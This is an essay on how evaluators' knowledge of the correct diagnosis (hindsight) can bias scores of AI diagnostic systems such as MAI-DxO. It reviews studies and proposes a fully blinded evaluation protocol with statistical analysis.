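Reviewing responses one at a time is less likely to detect a slight bias toward the right diagnosis spread over many of them. Five invented findings might each be quite plausible but slightly more typical of the right diagnosis than of its rivals. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.3, together they would multiply the odds of the right diagnosis by 3.7. Zhu and colleagues found only a small effect of this kind in simulated laboratory results, but SDBench's gatekeeper also invents answers about symptoms and examinations.

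A more direct check would be to run the same cases with two gatekeepers, one with the full case file and one with a file from which the diagnosis and anything that states it have been deleted. If the tested model scored equally well with both, the gatekeeper's knowledge would matter little. If it scored higher with the informed gatekeeper, researchers would have to find out how much of the difference came from that gatekeeper's hints and how much from contradictory findings given by the blind one.

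Hindsight can also enter through the opening summary. Nori and colleagues give an example about a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who had a fever and whose lungs were not supplying enough oxygen. Imaging showed cloudy areas in his lungs, and his hematocrit, the share of his blood made up of red cells, was unusually high at 56.9%. The summary gives only this one blood result, though a hospital would have many for a man this ill, and the journal's authors knew his diagnosis when they wrote up the case.

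Doctors and models received the same summaries and used the same kind of gatekeeper, so any hints were available to both. Those hints would distort the comparison only if one side made better use of them, perhaps by making more requests. OpenAI's o3 model, used on its own, ordered tests costing an average of $7,850 per case, while the doctors spent $2,963. But one version of MAI-DxO, the system Microsoft built for this benchmark, got 79.9% of cases right for $2,396 per case, so its lead over the doctors did not depend on spending more on tests.

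### Hidden cases and an automated judge

MAI-DxO directs a language model to play five doctors, who debate what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. For example, one keeps a ranked list of possible conditions, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. MAI-DxO's designers could have chosen whichever roles and instructions scored best on the test cases.

To prevent this, they hid the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, from the development team and did not run any version of the system on them until the methods were final. MAI-DxO did about as well on these cases as on the other 248, so tuning to known cases does not explain its score. Most of the hidden cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization is also an unlikely explanation. However, hiding cases from developers doesn't remove hindsight from the cases themselves,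 because the same journal published all 304 after the diagnoses were known.

A third program, based on o3, used the full case file and a rubric written by physicians to score each final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or more meant that the core disease was right and the patient's treatment would be largely the same, and the diagnosis counted as correct. An answer of "adrenal problem" in a case of Addison's disease would probably score 3 and count as wrong.

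To check the judge, Microsoft's physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors. The judge and the physicians agreed strongly, with a κ of 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. They disagreed on only five of the 112, and in four of these the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. The judge used the same model that ran the best versions of MAI-DxO, so it might have favored answers that resembled its own, but these disagreements suggest that it wasn't lenient in general. Repeating the check with outside physicians who can't tell which answers came from MAI-DxO would settle this more firmly.

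In this 2025 version, the most accurate form of MAI-DxO got 85.5% of all 304 cases right. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9% on the hidden cases, and the best scored 41%. They were generalists working without colleagues, search engines or reference books, which put them at a disadvantage unrelated to hindsight. Nori and colleagues had banned online searches so that the doctors could not find the published cases.

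### The version published in 2026

Microsoft published a revised study in Science in October 2026, with newer models, more help for the doctors and a second set of cases. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency-department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

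The doctors who scored 36% on the journal cases could use textbooks and online references. Without these, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 22%, close to the 20% in the first study. The earlier comparison therefore made MAI-DxO's advantage look larger than it would have been against doctors working normally. Specialists, who would usually see such patients, still did not take part.

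MAI-DxO's score was slightly lower than the best figure from 2025, even though the strongest results now came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). Better models should normally raise the score, but the two headline figures may come from different versions of the system, so the small drop is not evidence that anyone removed a source of hindsight.

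The emergency cases are the more important change for evaluator hindsight because they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of hospital records, rather than from articles written to teach doctors about a solved case. MAI-DxO's score fell by only 3 points on the hospital records. It should have fallen sharply if MAI-DxO had depended heavily on clues in the journal's write-ups. However, the emergency patients had more typical illnesses, which may have made their cases easier and hidden a larger loss. The doctors' scores rose by about 11 points, which fits that explanation.

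Hospital records can also contain hindsight, because doctors add to them throughout a patient's stay. Zhu and colleagues found that later entries can make a case easier to diagnose. The safest test would use only what the hospital had recorded by the time the model answers.

### Records from before anyone knew

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and their colleagues used this approach for one of six experiments on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model first released in 2024. They took 76 real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians each gave a second opinion on every patient at three moments between triage, when a patient has just arrived, and admission to the hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*,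 2026). Each time, the model had only the records that doctors had at that moment.

The nurse who wrote the triage note could not have shaped it to fit the final diagnosis, because there wasn't one yet. This protects against hindsight better than asking an author who knows the diagnosis to be neutral, or having a language model rewrite a finished case. The physicians who graded the answers needed the final diagnosis, but they did not know whether a person or the model had given each answer.

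At triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the two physicians, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). A model that is now old could therefore diagnose most of these patients from text written without hindsight. Hindsight can still raise scores on other tests, but it can't fully explain models' success at diagnosis.

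The lead was no longer statistically significant at admission, as allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the study. By then the record included the results of a full examination, which could have helped the physicians catch up. With 76 patients, the experiment could also have missed a small remaining difference.

Later records also show what doctors suspected. If a doctor has ordered a cortisol test, anyone who reads the record can infer that the doctor was thinking about the adrenal glands. This isn't hindsight, since the doctor didn't know the diagnosis, and a program that gives second opinions in a hospital would have the same clue. But it makes the later scores weaker evidence that the model would have suggested the test without that clue. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, makes the related point in the Science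 Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model was giving second opinions, not making decisions about patients in real time.

Blind records also don't make the choice of cases blind, because researchers still have to leave out patients who never received a diagnosis.

The other five experiments had weaker protection. According to the same critique, they compared the model with doctors from earlier studies, whom other graders had scored on different cases. Someone who grades only the model's answers knows where they came from, and any disagreement between the old and new graders would look like a difference between the model and the doctors. In one of these experiments, on treatment decisions, the model led by 55 percentage points, and it's impossible to say how much of that lead came from the model.

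In SDBench, the model must decide what to ask, but a program that has the diagnosis answers its questions, and people who knew the diagnosis wrote the journal cases. In the emergency-department experiment, the early records came from people who didn't know the diagnosis, but the model could not ask the patient anything. A test with real, undiagnosed patients could combine the strengths of both, because the patient can answer any question truthfully and nobody in the room knows the right diagnosis.

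Microsoft plans a study of this kind with Beth Israel Deaconess. EconoTimes reports that patients will talk to MAI-DxO and that researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. Microsoft has not given a start date.

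## How much does hindsight raise a score, and can it lower one?

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how much a model's score rises when its operators know the diagnosis. Researchers could measure this by giving a group of operators the same cases and the same model, and choosing at random which operators learn the reference diagnosis. The operators would have to write their own prompts and follow-ups, because someone who only pastes in a fixed text can't pass on what they know. The graders would not know who had entered which case. The score inflation caused by operators would be the model's accuracy with informed operators minus its accuracy with uninformed ones.

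Such an experiment would need about 27 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting score inflation of 5 percentage points, or about 7 to detect 10 points, if operators generally vary as much as the three in a study by Meczner and colleagues. Those three entered the same vignettes under the same strict rules, and their accuracies differed by up to 13 points. Three people are a weak basis for this estimate, and people typing freely to a chatbot may vary more. The experiment would need fewer operators if each entered some cases informed and others blind, because each person would then be compared with themselves.

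A hindsight experiment would be much cheaper than measuring accuracy in daily life, because it could reuse cases whose diagnoses doctors have already confirmed. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) assume that only 0.5% of illness episodes are life-threatening emergencies, and calculate that a proper study of the advice symptom checkers give people at home would therefore need about 62,000 episodes.

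### Estimates from experiments with programs

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which programs rather than people wrote the case or chose the facts. Zhu and colleagues put an upper bound of 14 to 20 points on the effect of hindsight in the text of a case, but when they retested one model with a differently worded prompt, it gained only 7 to 10 points from the texts written later.

The gap also shrank when models could request information themselves. Six AI agents that could order up to eight examinations, with real results, scored 7.2 points higher with the summaries and 12.5 points higher with the discharge histories. Ling similarly found that the model scored 40.3 points higher with facts picked in retrospect than with facts it had obtained through three requests, but 24.9 points higher when it had made twelve. A model given more questions would therefore probably have found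 some of the information in a retrospective text anyway. If so, hindsight in the choice of facts should matter most in tests that allow no questions.

A gatekeeper's knowledge may matter more than its small average effect suggests. Zhu and colleagues separately analyzed 175 cases of a kind usually settled by laboratory tests. On these, the stronger of two agents scored 4 points higher when the gatekeeper had the diagnosis and the retrospective history than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint, possibly because the informed gatekeeper made patients more typical of their disease. When a real patient had a normal result on a test that the disease usually makes abnormal, the informed gatekeeper reported the abnormal result 61% of the time, compared with 39% for the less informed one. But the researchers chose this subgroup after the main test had shown no clear effect, and the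 history alone could have caused the difference.

Other evidence suggests that hindsight does not always raise scores. Triage scores were no lower on Reddit posts written before anyone had a diagnosis than on traditional vignettes. None of these experiments included a person who knew the answer and could write follow-ups or allow retries, so they don't measure how much such a person would raise a score.

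### Members of the public using a chatbot

Much larger gaps appear when ordinary people use a model instead of researchers giving it the whole case, but these gaps aren't necessarily the effect of hindsight. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment at Oxford, with 1,298 UK adults. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

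Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four doctors who had not been told the intended diagnoses supplied the list of acceptable conditions. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
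|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. They did worse at naming relevant conditions; the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

More than half of the 60-point drop in naming conditions happened after the model had mentioned a relevant one. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, or about 69% on average. So the score fell roughly 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people then listed, 38.7% were correct, so people were hardly better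 than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong earlier. In 16 of them, the first message left out facts the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

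Some participants who didn't know the answer asked closed, leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Blind operators can mislead a model this way, so informed operators might outscore them partly by avoiding wrong suggestions, even if they never suggest the right answer.

### Turning vignettes into conversations

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, removed the human users. In their test, called CRAFT-MD, a program plays the patient. It has a written vignette and answers the tested model's questions in everyday language. They used 2,000 vignettes, mostly from US medical licensing questions, and GPT-4 got these results:

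| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy with four answer options | Accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A one-paragraph summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

When GPT-4 was given answer options, it scored 19.3 points lower if it had to hold a conversation. Summarizing the conversation recovered 4.2 of those points without adding any facts, so about a fifth of the loss came from having the information scattered over many messages. The rest could be due to facts the model never asked about or to the patient's plainer wording. Without answer options, the summary made no significant difference.

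GPT-4 is now an old model, but later studies had similar results. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the test with questions from neurosurgery board exams and again found that accuracy fell in conversation. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In one case, a program played a patient who wrote that they were throwing up, maybe from food poisoning. The patient also had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The program revealed medical facts only if the model asked, except that the script made it reveal the skipped insulin at a certain point. The diabetes came up before that point in only one of six conversations. All the models recognized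 the danger once they had this information.

### Why these gaps do not measure hindsight

When a test changes from a full description to a conversation, the model gets fewer facts, in different words, over several turns, from an operator who may not know which facts matter. In the Oxford experiment, a person also wrote the final answer. Any of these changes could lower the score, and the experiments did not vary whether the operator knew the diagnosis.

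The user's skill alone might make a large difference. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. Medical students probably know better than the public which facts to enter and which suggestions to believe. The choice of cases also affected the results. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, while none of the students without one did.

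The gaps also don't measure any hindsight in the scenarios themselves. The Oxford participants and the models worked from the same ten texts, written by people who knew what each patient was supposed to have. The four doctors weren't told the diagnosis when they read these texts, but they included it in their lists every time, so the scenarios were clear. If that clarity came from hindsight, it could have raised the scores of both people and models without changing the gap between them.

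The Oxford result is still a good reason to doubt that the woman with Addison's disease could have diagnosed herself in year one. Even if the chatbot had suggested the disease, she might not have picked it out from the other suggestions. This problem is separate from hindsight, and blinding the operators would not remove it.

### How hindsight can lower a score

Hindsight can lower a model's score when an evaluator chooses cases because experts got them wrong, which requires knowing the right answer. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients. A model diagnoses 860 of the other 900 correctly but only 40 of these 100, because the same misleading symptoms lead it to the wrong diagnosis too. Its accuracy is 90% over all the patients but only 40% on a test made up of the doctors' failures.

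*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) reports low scores on a test of this kind, whose questions come from 211 language model mistakes confirmed by medical experts. Of the 12 models tested, the best three, all versions of GPT-5, each answered at least 39% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o and Mistral Large each answered at most 15% correctly. These figures help compare models on known weaknesses, but they don't measure how often the models are wrong in general. This choice of cases, like any other, does not count towards score inflation.

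Hindsight can lower a score when it leads the writer of a vignette to leave out evidence that seems unnecessary. A writer who knows that a patient has Addison's disease may think the salt craving and dark creases are enough, and not mention her weight loss. Suppose weight loss occurs in 80% of patients with Addison's and 20% of patients with the rival diagnosis. Mentioning it would multiply the odds of Addison's by 4. If the model instead has to ask about weight, and the operator must answer no about anything the vignette omits, that answer divides the odds by 4. The odds of the correct diagnosis are then 16 times lower than if the vignette had mentioned the weight loss.

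An informed writer may also fail to notice that a clue has become weaker. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had a language model rewrite 60 vignettes in patients' language without adding or removing facts. A physician who had not seen the tested models' answers compared the rewrites with the originals and rejected eight, four of them for softening the signs of urgency. The softened version might sound just as alarming to a writer who already knows the case is an emergency.

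An evaluator who worries about hindsight may overcorrect by deleting the salt craving to make the test fair, even though the woman mentioned it to every doctor she saw.

**Warning the model against the usual answer.** Suppose another tired patient has an underactive thyroid, a common condition that three doctors overlooked. The evaluator, impressed by how long the diagnosis took, writes, "Three doctors have missed this, so look beyond the obvious." The model may then reject the correct diagnosis and suggest something rare. Something like this happened in the radiology quiz, where both models abandoned a correct diagnosis after reading that common diseases were unlikely to be asked about. Nobody seems to have measured how often such warnings lead models away from the right answer.

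These effects could partly cancel out the help that informed operators give. Suppose that in a test of 100 cases, operators' knowledge turns 15 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones. The score rises by only 5 points, although the result changed in 25 cases. A direct experiment should therefore report the result for each case as well as the average.

### Should evaluators help the model as much as they can?

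A serious argument against making evaluators hold back is that people sometimes need to know the most a model can do, for example when deciding whether it could be dangerous or whether a hospital should adopt it. A short, bare prompt may badly understate that ability, and an evaluator who refuses to help would then be measuring their own poor prompting.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models a description of a severe asthma attack and varied only the answer format. When the models could reply freely, all five recommended emergency care in 25 out of 25 attempts. When they had to choose a letter from A to D, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 attempts and GPT-5.2 chose it in 4, while two Claude models still chose it every time. Anyone who saw only the letters would have concluded that Gemini could not recognize the emergency.

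Giving models more freedom in how they answer does not always raise their scores. On 60 vignettes from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, six models averaged 78.7% when they answered patient-style messages freely and 84.4% when they had to answer the same messages by choosing a lettered option. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since a free answer such as "go today, and call an ambulance if your breathing gets worse" is hard to place on a four-point scale. An evaluator who wants to find a model's best performance therefore has to try several formats.

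The argument justifies putting a lot of effort into helping the model, but not using the answer to do so. Animal researchers face the same choice. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that these researchers often wear opaque goggles or play recorded commands so that they can't give accidental clues. They can still train the animal well and give it a comfortable place to work.

A reader can separate fair help from hindsight by asking one question: could someone without the answer have given the same help?

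Hua and colleagues used the same general instruction in all four of their cases, including the vomiting patient. It told models to ask a few questions about things like age, severity, timing and danger signs before giving any advice, and it contained no facts about the patients. The models' first replies included home-care advice before the patient had answered anything in 9 of 12 conversations without the instruction, and in none with it. Someone who had never heard of these patients could have written the instruction, so it passes the test, and an evaluator who wants the best from a model can use it.

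But in the three conversations where the models had the instruction and the patient answered only what they asked, the models never learned of the diabetes before the scripted disclosure. Suppose an operator notices this and adds, "Ask whether the patient takes insulin." The model asks, learns about the skipped injection and recognizes possible ketoacidosis. This help fails the test because the operator used knowledge of what was wrong with the patient to choose that question from hundreds of possible ones.

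The instruction "Ask every patient about long-term illnesses and regular medicines" falls in between. It would also have uncovered the diabetes, but these are standard questions a doctor might ask anyone. An evaluator can fairly include it if they use it in every case. If they thought of it only after seeing the model fail on this patient, they should measure its benefit on new cases, because they chose it to fix a mistake they already knew about.

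Someone who doesn't know the answer could in principle ask about anything, including salt, so the relevant measure is how likely they would be to ask about salt at that point. As with the black-hole warm-up, researchers can find out by asking experts who don't know the answer, here doctors, what they would do next.

An evaluator may still want to test whether a model can recognize Addison's disease with every possible hint, for instance to find out whether it knows the disease at all. They should then report the score as recognition with hints, since an undiagnosed patient has nobody to provide the hints.

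## How can an evaluation be blinded from start to finish?

To get a score free of hints, an evaluator has to keep the diagnosis from everyone whose choices can affect the model's input. Earlier studies blinded only one or two of these jobs at a time. In the Boston emergency-department test, for example, the early records came from staff who didn't yet know the diagnosis. The proposed protocol below combines such safeguards, and nobody seems to have run all of it in a single test.

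One person, the custodian, holds the diagnoses and takes no other part in the test. The custodian should stay out of the room while the operators work, because the keeper of Clever Hans gave away four answers just by standing nearby.

### A proposed protocol

1. Record what patients say before anyone diagnoses them. A clinic could save each patient's first description word for word, with the date. For patients who already have a diagnosis, the best substitute is the earliest note in their file. This keeps hindsight out of the writing of the case.
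2. Fix the inclusion rule before the diagnoses arrive. The rule might cover every adult who comes to the clinic in March after at least two weeks of tiredness. Evaluators then can't pick the cases that make sense in retrospect. Some patients will still have no diagnosis a year later, and the evaluators should report how many.
3. Have a blind person prepare the case. This person removes names and corrects typing errors, but doesn't add or delete medical facts, and logs every change. This keeps hindsight out of the choice of facts.
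4. Develop the prompt on separate cases, then freeze it. This prevents leading prompts written for a particular patient, and it stops evaluators from choosing the prompt that scores best on the test cases.
5. Randomize the order of the facts where the sense allows. A patient's own account should stay in the order she told it, but past illnesses, medicines and test results can go in any order. Doctors who take the same test should get the same order as the model. Nobody can then put the decisive finding first on purpose.
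6. Use a blind operator or a script for the conversation. The operator answers the model's questions from the file, replies "not recorded" if the file has no answer, and asks nothing. If the protocol includes a follow-up message, it has fixed wording and goes out in every case. This prevents hints in follow-ups.
7. Fix the number of tries. If the model gets three sessions per case, it gets all three even when the first answer is right, and a rule written in advance turns the three answers into one. This rules out answer-dependent stopping.
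8. Hide the source of each answer from the graders. They receive the reference diagnoses only after the team has saved every answer, and they apply a scoring rule written before anyone saw one. This limits hindsight and favoritism in grading.
9. Publish every transcript, including those of failed sessions. Publication doesn't block hindsight at any stage, but it lets readers find a leading question that everyone on the team missed.

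"Not recorded" was a problem for Microsoft's gatekeeper because the people who wrote the case reports knew the diagnosis when they decided what to include. The answer gives away less here. If a note from the first visit doesn't mention salt, the doctor may not have suspected the adrenal glands, but nobody had made the diagnosis yet, so it can't have influenced what the doctor left out.

*Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) plans several of these steps for a different task, judging whether a clinical trial's methods could have distorted its results. The protocol compares ChatGPT with human reviewers, using 25 trials to develop the prompt and another 75 to test it. Two people put each trial to ChatGPT, and the main analysis uses one of the two answers, picked at random. If the rating is unclear, the operator may ask one more question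 and must record it. Because this question depends on the rating's clarity and not its correctness, being asked it doesn't reveal to the model whether it was right.

Rose and colleagues decided not to blind the operators, because the prompts were fixed and the protocol banned leading questions. That is a good reason where the prompt is fixed, but a weaker one for the extra question, which operators word themselves, since people who give hints often don't notice. Fixed wording for that question, such as "Please choose high, unclear or low", would solve this better than asking operators to be careful, because even operators who knew every answer would have no way to pass it on.

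Publishing transcripts would change current practice. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, found that authors infrequently shared their prompts and the chatbots' responses. Publishing patients' words raises privacy problems, so a team may have to remove identifying details or let outside researchers inspect the transcripts under supervision.

### Reasoning problems with sealed answers

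A reasoning problem usually comes from a researcher who once didn't know the answer. The question as they first wrote it, perhaps in a notebook or a grant application, corresponds to the patient's own words in a diagnosis test. That version may still contain false assumptions, such as the phage team's belief that every particle leaves the cell with a tail.

If no early version exists, a colleague who hasn't seen the solution can edit the question. For example, they can change "Prove that" to "Prove or disprove that" and include some false statements in the test. Otherwise the model can infer that every statement is true.

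The author then seals the solution. The First Proof mathematicians did this with encryption, but an author can also publish a hash, a short string that a program computes from the solution file. When the author later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the file is the same, because even a one-letter change would produce a different hash. If the answer is short, such as a whole number below 1,000, an outsider could hash all the candidates and see which one matches, so the author should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

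The author could still give hints, so someone else should run the model, with the prompt and number of tries fixed in advance. A program can grade a numerical answer, but a proof needs a referee who doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Releasing information in stages

Graders need the diagnosis eventually, but not from the start. Fingerprint examiners have a similar problem. They need the suspect's print to make a comparison, but once they have seen it, they may start to find its features in a smudge from the crime scene. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official investigation found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error, and the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect.

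Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015) called this approach linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure limits the changes examiners can make afterwards, and they should document any changes.

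An expanded version, LSU-E, covers all the information an expert needs. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist, for example, should begin with the body. *Operation makalu air crash* applies these criteria to the identification of crash victims. Its example of strongly biasing information comes from asking relatives, "did the deceased have his upper right tooth extracted?" Asking a tired patient whether she craves salt can bias a diagnosis in much the same way.

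A grader in an AI test could work in these stages:

1. Read the patient's facts and the model's argument, without the reference diagnosis, and score the reasoning.
2. Save that score.
3. Receive the reference diagnosis and score the final answer.
4. Change the reasoning score only with a written explanation, keeping both versions.

If the grader commits to a view of the argument before learning whether it led to the right diagnosis, outcome bias should decrease. It won't disappear, since a grader who is a good doctor may work out the diagnosis while reading.

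The team can also release the case to the model in stages and save its answer after the patient's first words, after the examination and after the test results. An evaluator then can't credit the model with a first-visit diagnosis that it made only after reading a cortisol result. The Boston researchers did something similar at three points.

The LSU-E criteria sometimes conflict. A biopsy report is objective and highly relevant, which favors showing it early, but it may also settle the diagnosis, so it should come late. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it's unclear how to apply the method at crime scenes. The method is easier to apply to a written case file, because the custodian can set the order in advance.

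*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines found an influence of confirmation bias. This is broad evidence that forensic examiners need some kind of protection, but it does not show how much of the bias staged release removes.

### An experiment that measures the bias

Blinding everyone protects a score from hindsight but doesn't show how much hindsight would have changed it. Comparing informed operators with blind ones would show this, and the proposed experiment adds operators who receive a false diagnosis. Three operators enter each case. One gets only the case, another also gets a card with the true diagnosis, and the third gets the case and a card with a plausible false diagnosis. The cards look alike, and both describe the diagnosis as confirmed. All three operators write their own prompts and follow-ups.

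With 200 cases and 12 operators, each operator would enter 50 cases. Each operator should work under all three conditions but never see the same case twice. For the false diagnoses, a doctor who doesn't know the true one could list everything that might explain the findings. The custodian would then remove the true diagnosis from the list and draw one of the others at random.

One precedent is *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, in which participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. The researchers chose at random which of the three to describe as having committed similar crimes. Participants thought that person looked more like the criminal and picked that person more often.

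The false card serves the same purpose as showing the helper a different picture in the facilitated-communication test. Suppose the model gives the diagnosis on the false card in 16 of 200 cases when the operator has no card, and in 36 when the operator holds it. The patients' findings were the same both times, so if the increase is too large to be chance, the operators are steering the model. The comparison with blind operators is essential because the model will sometimes give a plausible wrong diagnosis without any steering.

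An experiment with only true cards would be harder to interpret, because operators who know the answer might take more trouble or describe the case more clearly. But extra care shouldn't make the model name the false diagnosis on a card more often. False cards are also a more sensitive test when the model is already good, because it then makes few errors for true hints to correct.

Researchers need both true and false cards because a model might reject a hint that conflicts with the findings but accept one that fits them. True cards could therefore be inflating the score even if the answers don't shift towards the false diagnosis.

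Operators can't be told in advance that some cards are false, so the researchers would need ethical approval and would have to explain the deception afterwards. They should use only written cases, so that no patient receives advice based on a false diagnosis.

The same method could measure how hindsight affects the way cases are written. Doctors would write vignettes from the same raw records after receiving a true card, a false card or no card, and a script would enter the results.

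### Working out the result

Suppose the experiment produces these results for the blind operators and those with the true diagnosis:

| | Right with blind operator | Wrong with blind operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right with informed operator | 98 | 30 |
| Wrong with informed operator | 12 | 60 |

The model got 128 of the 200 cases right with informed operators (64%) and 110 with blind ones (55%), so score inflation was 9 percentage points. Only the cases with different results contribute to this difference. Let *b* be the 30 cases that were right only with informed operators, *c* the 12 that were right only with blind ones, and *n* the total:

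Score inflation = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 18/200 = 9%

Standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √40.38 / 200 ≈ 3.2%

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 3 to 15 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether a split as uneven as 30 to 12 could easily arise by chance:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 324/42 ≈ 7.7, which gives *p* ≈ 0.006

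If knowing the diagnosis made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 times in 1,000, or about 8 in 1,000 by an exact calculation.

The 12 cases that were right only with blind operators don't prove that hindsight did harm, because a model can answer the same case differently on another try. A second blind run of every case would show how often this happens. If the two blind runs also disagreed on about 24 cases, 12 in each direction, chance could account for all of the original 12.

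The calculation also treats the 200 cases as independent, but results tend to cluster by operator. One informed operator who habitually asks leading questions could produce most of the 30. Suppose there were ten pairs of operators, one informed and one blind, each pair entered 20 cases, and 5% of the variation in the differences came from which pair handled the case. The variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, and the interval would widen to roughly 0 to 18 points, which would make the same 9-point result much less convincing.

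Rotating the operators through all three conditions helps because it compares each person partly with themselves. The analysis should still account for who entered each case. Recruiting more operators may improve the estimate more than adding cases for the same few people.

### What current guidance covers

A team could follow the current guidance on AI health studies and still use operators who know every diagnosis. SCARF, a framework for testing symptom checkers, has the most detailed rules about cases and data entry. Kopka and Feufel recommend real cases that represent the people who will use the tool, with two panels of physicians to decide the correct advice. They suggest a practical minimum of 45 vignettes, which one evaluator can develop and enter in a reasonable time. If a tool gets about half of 45 cases right, though, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends about 15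 percentage points either way.

Under SCARF, at least two people enter every case and choose "not sure" when the vignette lacks the information needed to answer. The team then uses the advice that most of them received. Three people would be better than two, because two can tie. SCARF has no rule about whether the people entering cases may know the right answer, though the "not sure" requirement leaves them less room to use that knowledge.

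SCARF also includes a step that can select cases by their results. Evaluators first try the vignettes on some symptom checkers and remove any case that higher-scoring checkers are no more likely to solve. They may also remove cases that no checker solves. This can remove faulty vignettes, but it could also make the test easier. Kopka and Feufel therefore allow evaluators to keep an unsolved case if it is clinically plausible and physicians can solve it. Another safeguard would be to try the vignettes only on tools that won't be in the final test.

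The other main documents are reporting guidelines, which cover what authors should disclose. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) applies to biomedical research with language models. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), known as CHART, applies to tests of chatbots that give health advice or summarize medical evidence. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies to studies of diagnostic tests that use AI.

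| Guideline | What authors report about people who run the test | What they report about people who judge the results | What they report about prompts or outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Nothing on blinding | Qualifications, instructions and agreement | How they designed the prompts, and with what data |
| CHART | Nothing on whether they knew the answer | Whether they knew which chatbot they were assessing | The prompts and all responses |
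| STARD-AI | Whether they had the reference results | Whether those who set the reference diagnosis had the AI's results | Whether the outputs are stored and open to audit |

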